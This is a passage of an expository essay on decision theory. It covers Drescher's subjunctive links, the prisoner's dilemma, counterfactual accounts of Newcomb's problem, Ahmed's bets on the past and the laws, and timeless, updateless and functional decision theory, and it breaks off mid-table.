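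Drescher assumes that both players can find the correct answer and that each knows this about the other. He compares the situation to addition, where I can predict your sum by adding the same numbers myself. Similarly, he argues, if I, as a correct solver, were to cooperate, then cooperating would be what correct solvers do, so you would cooperate too. He concludes that I should cooperate for the sake of your cooperation, even though I can't cause it.

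A game theorist can accept the symmetry and still conclude that both players will defect, since assuming that they find the correct answer doesn't determine what that answer is. She can also use Drescher's own example of actions A6 and A7 against him. The agent in that example went wrong by supposing that it chose A6 while still assuming that it always chooses correctly. A player who supposes that she cooperates, and infers that cooperating must be correct, seems to make the same mistake.

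Drescher's argument can still work if the players reason in the same way, whether or not that way is correct. Two calculators with the same fault give the same wrong answer. If the other player's reasoning matches mine, her choice matches mine too, and I can leave open which choice is correct until I have compared the results. The argument then needs an account of when two people's reasoning counts as the same, which logical dependence is meant to provide in the later theories.

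Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players' choices don't always match. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *s*, whichever choice you make, cooperating is worth $99*s* and defecting is worth $1 × *s* + $100 × (1 − *s*) = $100 − $99*s*. Cooperating is better if *s* is above about 0.505. But for Drescher's purposes, *s* should count only the matches due to a subjunctive link. It should exclude those that occur because, for example, the players grew up in the same town, which might lead them to choose alike much as a gene can link smoking to cancer. Drescher says he knows of no entirely satisfactory account of how strong the subjunctive link is between people who are less than perfectly rational.

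Drescher nevertheless hopes to extend the argument to ethics. The person you help often isn't the person who helps you, but your decision to help one stranger may mirror another stranger's decision to help you. On his view, this can give you a reason to help even if you already know that they have helped you. He compares this to the transparent boxes, where the agent also acts for the sake of something it already has, and he notes the resemblance to the Golden Rule. The extension therefore faces the objection about the visible million, since someone who has already received help can ask how that help could depend on what she does now.

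### Is the dilemma really Newcomb's problem?

The jacket of *Good and Real* calls the prisoner's dilemma "arguably reducible to Newcomb's Problem". Lewis went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, and differs from Newcomb's Problem only in inessential details. But Lewis thought it rational to defect, so the equivalence doesn't favour cooperation by itself. It only means that people should give matching answers to the two problems.

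Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects Lewis's claim that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, including the version in which it is two Newcomb problems side by side. Wei Dai thinks Drescher's argument about the dilemma fails because Drescher overlooked a difference between the two problems.

The incentives do differ. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has nothing to gain from a mismatch between her prediction and the agent's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would get $100 by defecting while the other cooperated, so both have a reason to look for a difference between them that would allow this. The agent in Newcomb's problem would also like to fool the predictor, but the predictor's simulation already includes any attempt to do so.

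Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives are different. He suggested that a player could treat deciding to search for a way to defect as a defection, or as a chance of one. If the other player reasons the same way, she searches too, and both do worse. This argument works as long as the players are symmetric in whether they search as well as in their final choice.

In Dai's example, the symmetry may break down earlier. Two people each design an AI, and the two AIs then play one round of the dilemma without seeing each other's programs. If the designers would defect in a dilemma of their own, they have the same reason to build AIs that defect. An AI may reason exactly like its opponent, but that doesn't help if its designer expected this and programmed it to defect anyway. Dai's objection doesn't refute Drescher's case, because his idealised players are symmetrical by definition, but it does make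 the case a poor guide to games between real people, who differ in many ways and have a reason to exploit the differences.

### Is the link just a correlation, or just a cause?

Peter McCluskey (2009), who also reviewed *Good and Real*, agreed with Drescher's conclusions but not his reasoning. He described the subjunctive link as something between a correlation and a cause, but couldn't see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it was causal. He preferred to say that taking one box causes the predictor to put in the money.

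Some correlations clearly aren't subjunctive links. A careful pedestrian's crossing is excellent evidence that the road is clear, but she can't clear the road by stepping out. The correlation exists only because she looks first, as with Tamsin's umbrella and the rain. It would disappear if she crossed in order to clear the road. But if an agent takes one box in order to get the million, the simulation includes that reasoning, so the million is still there.

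McCluskey could reply that a correlation this robust deserves to be called causal. An earlier example makes this reply attractive. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagines facing Newcomb's problem 20,000 times, often choosing as randomly as he can and always at the last moment. Each time, the opaque box turns out to contain a message that correctly predicted his choice. Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causing for getting things done. Whether we call it causal may make little difference to someone deciding what to do.

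McCluskey also offers a way to make the link an ordinary causal one. He thinks people may make a choice some time before they notice that it is irrevocable. If the agent has in effect already chosen when the predictor takes her snapshot, its choice comes before the money and can cause it. This is plausible when the gap is a few minutes. It doesn't work for the raised hand, because Drescher didn't exist a billion years ago to make a choice. Anyone who accepts a means-end link in that case needs either backward causation or a link that isn't causal.

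The following table compares what the three links recommend.

| Situation | Causal link | Evidential link | Subjunctive link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, large box opaque | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Million visible in a transparent box | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Prisoner's dilemma with matching reasoners | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The subjunctive link therefore differs from the other two in the actions it leads an agent to choose. But a designer couldn't build it into an agent from these examples alone, because they don't show how to handle a new case. In the talk, Drescher says that the theory in his book could count as "modified evidentialist". The transparent boxes show roughly what the modification does. An evidential agent assesses each action given everything it has seen, whereas Drescher's agent lets some of what it has seen vary with the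 action. If it let everything vary, it would step in front of the truck and expect the road to be clear.

Drescher presents his cases as tests that a successful theory must pass, and he thinks such a theory shouldn't leave us lamenting our own rationality. This comes close to asking that the theory be successful, a standard that a causal theorist can object to here as she did before. Dai, who said he had trouble making sense of the subjunctive link, later reported that Drescher had come to consider both the book's approach and his metacircular one inadequate. According to Dai, Drescher had started over and found updateless decision theory more promising, though perhaps not right either.

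## What should be held fixed when an agent supposes that it acts?

Drescher and the two-boxer disagree about the sentence "if I took one box, it would contain a million dollars" because Drescher holds the laws of nature fixed when supposing the act, while the two-boxer holds the past fixed. An instruction to follow subjunctive links is therefore incomplete unless the designer also gives the agent a rule for what to hold fixed.

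### Keeping the past

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something were the case. On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in the closest possible worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the closest ones are those most like ours. Gibbard and Harper built a version of causal decision theory on this idea in 1978. Kment gives their formula as, in effect,

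U(*a*) = Σ P(*a* □→ *o*) × U(*o*)

where *a* □→ *o* means that outcome *o* would result if the agent did *a*.

The formula is only as definite as the meaning of "closest". On Lewis's rule, the closest worlds match ours until shortly before the act. A small breach of the laws of nature then brings the act about, and everything afterwards follows the laws. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed gives the example of Richard Nixon, who has not pressed the button on his washing machine. To find out what would have happened if he had, we keep the whole past, let one extra neuron fire in his brain, and follow the laws from there. We find that his clothes would have been ready an hour later.

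A counterfactual read this way is called non-backtracking, because we don't reason from the act back to earlier conditions. But people sometimes reason backwards. Noonan's *Two-boxing is irrational* describes someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep who went to bed at midnight and got up at 8 a.m. He can truly say that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10.

### Imaging and conditioning

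Imaging turns an agent's present probabilities into its probabilities on the supposition that it acts. It moves the probability of each possibility in which the agent doesn't do the act to the closest possibility in which it does. Conditioning, which evidential agents use, discards the possibilities in which the agent doesn't do the act and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, and trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time. The table shows how its probabilities change when it supposes that it takes one box.

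| Possibility | Before | Conditioning | Imaging, same contents | Imaging, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning keeps the first two rows and doubles their probabilities. For the first kind of imaging, the closest possibility is one where the box has the same contents, so the 0.495 for "two boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty", and the 0.005 for "two boxes, full" moves to "one box, full". The box is full with probability 0.5, as it was before the supposition. Fusco takes the key feature of imaging to be that it leaves a state's probability unchanged if the agent is certain that its act has no causal influence on that state. One box is then worth $500,000 and two boxes are worth $501,000.

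In the last column, the closest possibility is the one where the predictor is right or wrong as she was before. The 0.495 for "two boxes, empty" now moves to "one box, full", which gives the same result as conditioning. Imaging therefore doesn't favour either answer to Newcomb's problem until someone specifies which possibilities are close.

### Reasoning backwards

In 1981, Terence Horgan gave the counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem a backtracking reading. If the agent were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and put the million in, and if the agent were to take both, she would have foreseen that and left the box empty. Each option then has the same value as in the evidential calculation, so the agent takes one box.

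Dorst (2013) argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper's own formula recommends taking one box. An agent that is confident the predictor will be right, whatever the agent does, presumably thinks the predictor is also right in nearby possible worlds. So in the closest world where the agent takes one box, the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. But Dorst relies on an intuitive sense of closeness, and Lewis's is stricter. If the agent in fact takes both boxes, the closest one-box world on Lewis's rule has the same past, including the prediction of two boxes, so the predictor is wrong there. This can be true even if the predictor is right in every world where no law of nature is broken.

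Noonan allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate that their counterfactuals don't backtrack, but he objects to the two-boxer's aim. A two-boxer who has made up his mind expects only $1,000 and admits that he will get $1 million if he takes one box. His aim must therefore be to get more than he *would* if he took one box. Noonan argues that such an aim justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces another aim that can be described without "would".

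His example is a businessman whose one aim is to do better than his rival would in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million with honest effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he thinks his rival would make $1 million. This gives him the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal. The two-boxer thinks he would get nothing by taking one box, so his plain aim is to get more than nothing. But he can't deny that he will also achieve that aim if he takes one box.

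A two-boxer can reject the principle, since she thinks choosing means comparing an act with what would happen otherwise. The principle also doesn't help Drescher with the transparent boxes. An agent that can see the million will get it whichever way it chooses, so the simple aim of having the most money favours taking both.

### Is the rule chosen to suit the verdict?

If two-boxers defended Lewis's rule by pointing out that it leads to taking both boxes, they would be assuming the answer in dispute. Ahmed remarks that a theory with backtracking counterfactuals wouldn't deserve to be called causal. That may be right about the name, but it isn't a reason for an agent to follow a theory that deserves the name.

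Better evidence for holding the past fixed is that people do much the same in cases without a predictor. Kment adapts an example from Dorothy Edgington in which you decline to buy lottery ticket 17, which then wins a random draw. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, so you are holding the draw fixed even though it came after your decision. But if the company had used a different, equally fair machine, it doesn't seem true that 17 would still have won. The judgments differ because the choice of machine causally influences the draw and your purchase doesn't. Kment concludes that the closest worlds are those that best match ours in whatever the supposed change doesn't causally affect.

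This supports the two-boxer's rule independently of Newcomb's problem, but it is evidence about how people talk, and the sleeper's remark shows that they also talk in ways that don't follow the rule. If Kment is right, the rule also makes a designer's task harder, because the agent must know what affects what before it can tell which counterfactuals are true. Ahmed has devised several decisions that would test the rule more fairly, because in them the two-boxers' own judgement goes against it.

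### A bet on the past

In Ahmed's story, Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, but that she is still free. Billy offers her a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now lower her hand. She takes the first bet by raising her hand and the second by lowering it.

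| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Let *p* be Suzie's probability for P. She can't affect the world of 10 million BC, so on Lewis's rule P has this probability whichever act she supposes:

- Raise: $10*p* − $1 × (1 − *p*) = $11*p* − $1
- Lower: $1 × *p* − $10 × (1 − *p*) = $11*p* − $10

Raising her hand has an expected payoff $9 higher than lowering it, whatever the value of *p*. But if Suzie raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. Both she and a bookmaker can work this out beforehand, so the bookmaker could take a dollar from any causal agent each time it played. The calculation is wrong because it gives weight to the $10 prize for raising her hand, which she is certain nobody can win.

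This is Drescher's raised-hand case with a monetary payoff added, and the subjunctive and evidential links both favour lowering the hand. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked agreed, including causal theorists, many of whom would still take both boxes from an infallible predictor. But Schwarz writes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that raising the hand looks better to him, so far as he has any intuition.

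Causal theorists have tried several ways out:

- They could delete the two outcomes that can't occur, which leaves a loss of $1 against a gain of $1. Ahmed answers that their own formula gives those outcomes weight, so deleting them means changing the theory.
- They could adopt Price's agency theory and say that Suzie's act causes the ancient state. Ahmed objects that every human act would then affect all the past events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this result is still about causation.
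- They could deny that determinism leaves Suzie a real choice. Ahmed replies that probabilistic laws are enough to cause trouble.

To see the last point, suppose the ancient state makes a proposition Q true for 20% of the people who raise their hands and 80% of those who lower them. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. The causal agent raises its hand, since that pays $2 more whether or not Q is true. On average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents and people who lower them gain 20 cents.

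The decision theorist James Joyce also thinks that an agent has no real choice if the past determines its act, and that it should therefore weigh its options as though determinism were false. Kment objects with an example in which an agent can bet on or against determinism. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 otherwise. Someone who followed Joyce's advice would bet against determinism to win $1, even if they were nearly certain of losing $1,000,000.

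### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's other main case concerns the laws of nature. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) describes a scientist who must endorse or deny L, a deterministic system of laws, and who cares only about being right. She is 99% confident in L, so she should clearly endorse it.

On Lewis's rule, L can't survive the supposition that she acts differently. The past and L together determine what she does, so if the past stays as it is and she does something else, L is false. Let *e* be the probability that she endorses L, whether or not it is true, and suppose that if L is false it would be false whatever she did. There are three cases:

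1. L is true and she endorses it (0.99*e*). Endorsing makes her right. But if she denied L, it would be false, so denying would make her right too.
2. L is true and she denies it (0.99 × (1 − *e*)). Denying makes her wrong. If she endorsed L, it would be false, so endorsing would make her wrong too.
3. L is false (0.01). Only denying makes her right.

If being right is worth 1, endorsing the theory is worth 0.99*e* and denying it is worth 0.99*e* + 0.01, so the causal agent denies the theory even though it is almost sure the theory is true.

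The same problem can arise in choices that have nothing to do with physics. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz discusses an example from Cian Dorr. Frank has devoted his life to defending L, which is true, and is deciding whether to give $1,000 to charity. If he probably won't give it, Lewis's rule implies that L would probably be false if he did, and his life's work would then have been a mistake. He would therefore have a strong reason not to give, however much he would like to.

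Dorr and Jeremy Goodman instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly, which gives the right answer to both of Ahmed's bets. But Williamson and Sandgren describe another scientist, who is convinced of determinism and nearly certain that the universe was once in a particular state, H. On Dorr's rule, H could be false if she acted differently, so she may deny H for the same bad reason as before. It is irrational to bet against something you are almost sure of, even if, as they admit, it may sound harmless to say that the remote past would have been slightly different.

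Another idea, from the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, is to count an outcome only if the act would cause it or it holds anyway. Frank could then give to charity, since his gift wouldn't cause L to be false. Schwarz changes the example so that Frank wants Tim, who believes whatever Frank tells him, to have a true belief about L. On Lewis's rule, if Frank denied L, L would be false, and Frank's words would cause Tim to have a true belief. So on Sobel's proposal, Frank should still deny L.

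Schwarz describes the underlying difficulty in *Decision-making under determinism*. An agent controls neither the past nor the laws of nature, so it seems that it should hold both fixed. But under determinism the two together settle what it does, so if it holds both fixed, it can't suppose that it does anything else.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turns this difficulty into a dilemma. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent is confident of, and let H now state that the past was such that, by D, the agent raises its hand. It faces two problems:

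- In the first, raising its hand wins a prize if D is true, and lowering it wins the same prize if D is false.
- In the second, it gets a million dollars if H is true, whatever it does, and an extra thousand if it lowers its hand.

Causal theorists would like to raise the hand in the first, which backs the theory they believe, and lower it in the second, which is a Newcomb problem. Elga assumes that an agent never gives any probability to a case where D is true and the agent does something that D and the past rule out. Fusco sets out his proof, which can be put as follows:

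1. Suppose the agent raises its hand. If D is true, H must be true too, so D is at most as probable as H.
2. Suppose instead that it lowers its hand. If H is true, D must be false, so H is at most as probable as D's being false.
3. Lowering is right in the second problem, however small the extra payment, only if H is at least as probable on the supposition of lowering as on that of raising.
4. It follows that D is at most as probable, supposing the agent raises its hand, as D's being false, supposing it lowers it. In the first problem, raising is then no better than lowering.

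Fusco replies that the proof uses the same starting probabilities in both problems. An agent that learns what the prizes are may change its mind about what it is likely to do, and therefore about what the past was probably like. This is reasonable for an agent that thinks the past determines its choice. Other causal theorists reject Elga's assumption or give up taking both boxes in some cases.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

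Williamson and Sandgren reject the assumption. Their agent also considers impossible worlds, such as one where the past and L determine that the scientist endorses L, L is true, and she denies L. If the closest worlds hold both the past and the laws fixed, the scientist is wrong to deny L whenever L is true. Endorsing is then worth 0.99 and denying 0.01. The scientist who is nearly sure of H also gets the right answer.

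The impossibility has to be limited. The philosopher Daniel Nolan, whose account they use, points out that a world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer to ours than one where every statement is true. Without such a limit, the closest world where the scientist denies L might be one where she also endorses it.

For readers who don't want impossible worlds, Williamson and Sandgren suggest treating a bet on L as a bet that L holds in the actual world. If the scientist had denied L, some law would have failed in the world where she did so, but L would still hold in ours, so she would lose the bet. To anyone who insists that the bet concerns L itself, they reply that the scientist doesn't face a genuine decision, because what each act would lead to then depends on which one she chooses. This reply seems less convincing than the first, since it gives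 her no advice.

Neither suggestion tells Suzie to lower her hand. For her case, Sandgren and Williamson propose in a separate article that agents should give no weight to outcomes they take to involve a breach of the laws, such as the $10 prize for raising her hand. Kment objects that the two bets then need two unrelated repairs, and that a small change brings the problem back. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday that lands tails 60% of the time. Raising your hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could now win or lose without a breach of the laws, so the proposal excludes no outcome. Raising has the higher causal value (0.6*p* + 0.4, against 0.6*p* for lowering), although people who raise their hands win 40% of the time and people who lower them win 60%. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and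 Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon also doubts that the proposal leads to taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.

These theories presuppose a lot of causal knowledge. The agent needs a list of Lewis's dependency hypotheses and must be able to tell that the past and the laws of nature don't depend on its choice. The separate proposal also requires it to recognise which outcomes would break a law of nature.

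### Keeping whatever the decision doesn't affect

Kment's agent holds fixed the facts that its decision doesn't causally affect, which include the laws and normally the whole past. When it assesses an act, it discards any possibility in which those facts rule the act out, then works out what the act would lead to in the remaining possibilities. When Suzie considers raising her hand, she discards the cases where P is true and expects to lose $1. When she considers lowering it, she discards the cases where P is false and expects to win $1.

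If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine its act, discarding the possibilities in which those facts rule out the supposed act gives the same result as conditioning on the act, as in the evidential theory. If the agent is certain that the facts don't determine its act, it discards nothing and gets the causal theory's result. If it is uncertain, it takes a weighted average of the two results.

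The average favours one box even when the agent thinks it unlikely that the past determines its choice. In the Newcomb example, suppose the agent gives that hypothesis a 10% probability and, given the hypothesis, thinks it equally likely to take one box or two. When it considers taking one box, it discards the half of this 10% in which the past makes it take two, so the hypothesis keeps a weight of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The weight is the same when it considers taking two boxes. One box is then worth about 0.053 × $990,000 + 0.947 × $500,000, or $526,000, and two boxes are worth about $475,000. The agent takes one box unless it gives the hypothesis a probability below about 0.2%.

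The theory also treats facts that determine an act very differently from facts that almost determine it. An agent takes both boxes if it is certain that the past gives one of its acts a 99.99% chance and no more, but takes only one if it is certain that the past determines its act. Kment replies that the relevant conditional probabilities do change suddenly, because only full determination rules an act out. This explains the jump, but it is still odd that so much money depends on a difference the agent could hardly detect.

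The table below compares the rules on Ahmed's two bets and the bet on H. The correct answers are to lower the hand, endorse L and endorse H, at least if the agent's choice gives it no evidence about L or H.

| What the agent holds fixed | Bet on P | Bet on L | Bet on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past | Raise | Deny | Endorse |
| The laws | Lower | Endorse | Deny |
| Both, with impossible worlds | Raise | Endorse | Endorse |
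| Unaffected facts that leave room for the act | Lower | Endorse | Endorse |

Kment's agent needs causal beliefs about what its decision affects and an opinion on whether the unaffected facts determine its act. Unlike an agent that chooses acts for their effects, it doesn't have to judge which act is the most effective cause of what it wants.

### Counterfactuals without causes

Hedden (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* that agents should use counterfactuals without appealing to causation. He thinks the resulting theory differs from causal decision theory in three kinds of cases and is better in all of them.

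The first is overdetermination, where an act causes something that would have happened anyway. In one of Kment's examples, you and Mary each have a button. The first press today will improve the world tomorrow, and later presses do nothing. You can press yours only before 8 p.m., and you are certain that Mary will press hers soon after. If you press, you cause the improvement, but the world will improve anyway. So if you don't care who causes it, pressing is no better than not pressing. Yet an agent that valued acts by their effects would think it had to press.

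The second is constitution, where an act is itself the good outcome rather than a cause of it. If Frank wants to speak the truth, his speaking truly is not an effect of his words, and Schwarz points out that a theory restricted to effects would leave it out. The third is determinism, where the past or the laws would be different if the agent acted differently, even though its act can't cause that difference.

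Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* disputes the contrast. He notes that the earliest versions of causal decision theory used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation, which became prominent only when later writers gave the theory its name. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, he argues that some apparent problems for causal decision theory are really problems for theories of what to suppose when we imagine an act. This fits Ahmed's bets, since the answers change with the rule for closeness while the formula stays the same, but it doesn't help an agent choose the rule.

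Hedden's formula mentions no causes, but his agent still has to know which counterfactuals are true. If Kment is right about the lottery, the agent can't know this without knowing what its act affects. Lewis's rule requires the agent to know less, mainly the laws and the order of events in time. But the rule has an exception for acts that affect the past, so the agent must at least know whether its own act is one of them.

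## Can logical dependence serve as the built-in criterion?

The rules compared so far start by supposing an act, such as raising a hand or taking a box, and differ over what else to keep unchanged. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory starts instead with the computation that produces the act. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out. If a predictor's simulation runs the same computation, the simulation's result varies with the agent's act. Events that vary together in this way are logically dependent on the computation.

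### The timeless formula

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives the formula. The agent takes the action *a* with the highest value of

TEU(*a*) = Σ P(C yields *a* □→ *o* | R) × U(*o*)

The terms mean the following:

- C is "this computation", the calculation the agent is performing as it evaluates the formula.
- "C yields *a* □→ *o*" means that outcome *o* would result if C had the output *a*.
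- R is what the agent knows about the rest of the universe, including the state in which C started.
- U(*o*) is the utility of the outcome, and the sum runs over the outcomes.

Because C contains the formula, the formula has to refer to itself. Yudkowsky does this with a technique from the logician Kurt Gödel. The same technique lets a programmer write a program that prints its own text.

The causal agent performs surgery on its physical act, while the timeless agent performs surgery on C's output, which cuts the arrows from C's starting state to that output. Yudkowsky suggests that the agent may need this cut to avoid an infinite regress, since it would otherwise have to predict its own output to decide on it.

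The agent still uses what it knows about its starting state. In the smoking example, an agent with the craving has a 35% risk of cancer whether or not it smokes, so it smokes. Yudkowsky points out that a causal agent that uses the average risk of 14% makes the same choice but gets the probability wrong. One reader objected that the gene might only strengthen a desire everyone has, so an agent couldn't tell from its desire whether it carried the gene. Such an agent would be unsure of its risk but would still smoke, because supposing a different output doesn't change the probability that it carries the gene.

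### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's argument for putting computations in the causal graph begins with an example. Someone puts copies of a letter in two envelopes and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. If you haven't read the original, opening one envelope tells you what is in the other, because the contents have a common cause. Once you have read the original, opening one tells you nothing new about the other. Under the rules of causal graphs, your remaining uncertainty about two events must be independent if neither causes the other, you know the state of all their common causes, and you haven't observed any common effect.

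Suppose a factory on Earth makes two calculators, sets both to work out 123 × 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. You inspect every part of them before they leave, but you don't do the multiplication. If you later see 56,088 on the Venus display, you can be almost certain that the Mars display shows the same number. Your uncertainty about the displays was correlated, even though you knew the complete physical state of their common cause.

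Suppose you have worked out only that the answer lies between 56,000 and 57,000 and ends in 8. That leaves 100 candidates, so you give 56,088 a probability of 1%. The probability that both displays show 56,088 is also about 1%, whereas it would be 0.01% if the displays were independent.

Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs another common ancestor, a node for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. In the discussion under Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), he adds that such a node behaves much like a cause when calculators make mistakes. Suppose two calculators show 17 and a third shows 18. If each is right 90% of the time and you initially thought 17 and 18 equally likely, the odds in favor of 17 are 0.9² × 0.1 to 0.1² × 0.9, or 9 to 1.

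The argument is convincing as an account of what an agent with limited time should believe. An agent that could calculate everything instantly wouldn't need the node, and Yudkowsky admits that enough analysis removes this kind of uncertainty. But the argument doesn't determine where to perform surgery on the graph. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) says that people can use his diagrams without accepting his way of choosing. A two-boxer could add the node to her graph and still perform surgery at the physical act.

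### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent has read its own program and knows that the predictor has a copy, but doesn't yet know what it will choose. Its choice and the prediction are correlated but neither causes the other, so by the calculator argument both must come from the unknown output of the agent's computation. If the agent supposes that the output is "one box", the prediction changes to match, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. The expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, as in the evidential calculation.

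The timeless agent therefore takes one box and also smokes, though Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently choose both. Nozick had asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion. On Yudkowsky's account, the prediction depends on the agent's computation, but the gene does not.

Yudkowsky also looks for a difference that a causal theorist would recognise. In his example, a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and causes fatal throat abscesses, but chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. A causal agent that could make a binding resolution before Newcomb's problem would resolve to take only the opaque box, because the predictor would then put the million in it. It would have no reason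 to resolve to avoid gum. This shows that the cases differ, but a causal theorist can again reply that the value of a commitment doesn't settle what to choose when facing the boxes.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a selfish traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $100 once they arrive. Nobody can force him to pay, and not paying will have no later consequences. Causal and evidential agents would both refuse to pay once in the city, since they would already be safe. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert.

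Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time. The timeless agent compares the two outputs:

- Pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $100) = $989,901
- Don't pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent that reasons by logical dependence pays the driver even after it has reached the city. It recalculates everything that depends on its output, including facts it has already observed, and concludes that the driver would probably have left it behind if it were not going to pay. Yudkowsky stresses that the agent need not have promised or resolved to pay. It would pay even if the driver had made her prediction without its knowledge, provided she was predicting its choice and not guessing.

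The traveller in the city is in the same position as Drescher's agent, who can see the million. The Arbital article *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains that the timeless agent takes one box in that problem for the same reason. But it adds that a timeless agent that updates on what it sees doesn't always get the best results in such problems.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory. The agent is a program, S, that receives an input containing all its memories and observations and returns an output. To assess an output, S works out what would follow if it returned that output for that input. The most immediate consequence is that every program that runs S with that input gets that output. Dai treats the universe as one of these programs.

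In one of his examples, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The agent begins with $100. A slightly simplified version of Dai's program for this world is:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("heads") == "give $100":
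            balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
            balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

S appears twice, once where the agent acts and once inside the predictor. If the predictor is always right and S("heads") is "give $100", the balance is $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. If S("heads") is anything else, the balance is $100 either way. The agent therefore pays when it sees heads, even though it can no longer receive the $10,000. If the predictor is less reliable, the agent still pays as long as her accuracy is above 50.5%.

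The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't discard the tails case when it sees heads. But the agent can still learn from experience when learning is useful. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white ones, and before each draw it states the probability of red. It scores best on average by stating the proportion of red balls left, so after drawing one red ball it says 4/9, the same answer ordinary updating gives.

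Yudkowsky and Soares restate these ideas as functional decision theory. Their agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function F for an input *x*, and asks which output would have the best results. In the notation used for the causal theory, its formula is in effect

FEU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(F(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

This formula differs from the causal one only inside the "do". The agent sets the value of the function rather than the physical act, so everything else that depends on the same function changes too.

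### What a designer would have to supply

Dai's agent doesn't come with a causal graph, which might suggest that logical dependence can replace causal knowledge. But the agent does need the following:

- the world programs it cares about
- a utility function over the ways those programs could run
- a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates how the programs would run given each output
- the rule of maximising expected utility, which Dai calls a temporary placeholder

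Dai assumed the subroutine without explaining how it works. He also left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Yudkowsky thought the subroutine would need two parts. One would invent a causal graph, which he said was "still magic", and the other would use Pearl's method to update the graph for each output. On his view, Dai's agent also needs causal knowledge, inside the subroutine that Dai left unexplained.

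Dai wasn't sure he needed the graph. In the example with actions A6 and A7, he wanted the agent to assume that A6 was better, predict that a very similar agent would therefore choose A6 too, and then drop the assumption before calculating the value of the result. This avoids the original mistake as long as the agent keeps the two steps separate, but the subroutine still has to identify which other agents are similar enough.

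Yudkowsky's version also has a built-in assumption that the arrows run from mathematics to physical events. Changing the display on a calculator doesn't change what 123 × 456 is. The assumption seems safe, and it isn't a particular causal fact about the world. Deciding which physical events depend on which computations is much harder.

### One variable or two?

Drescher admired timeless decision theory and called it more promising than any other he knew, including his own. His main criticism was that it and Dai's theory might assume the answer to Newcomb's problem when they describe the problem. To show this, he gave two world programs for the version with transparent boxes. The first uses S for both the agent and the predictor's simulation:

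```
full = (predict(S, "full") == "one box")
```

The second uses another name in the predictor's simulation:

```
full = (predict(S1, "full") == "one box")
```

S1 is a fixed program that happens to be identical to S. Suppose S takes one box when it sees the million, and would take both boxes if the large one were empty. The two world programs then pay as follows.

| Supposed output of S on seeing the million | First program | Second program |
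|---|---|---|
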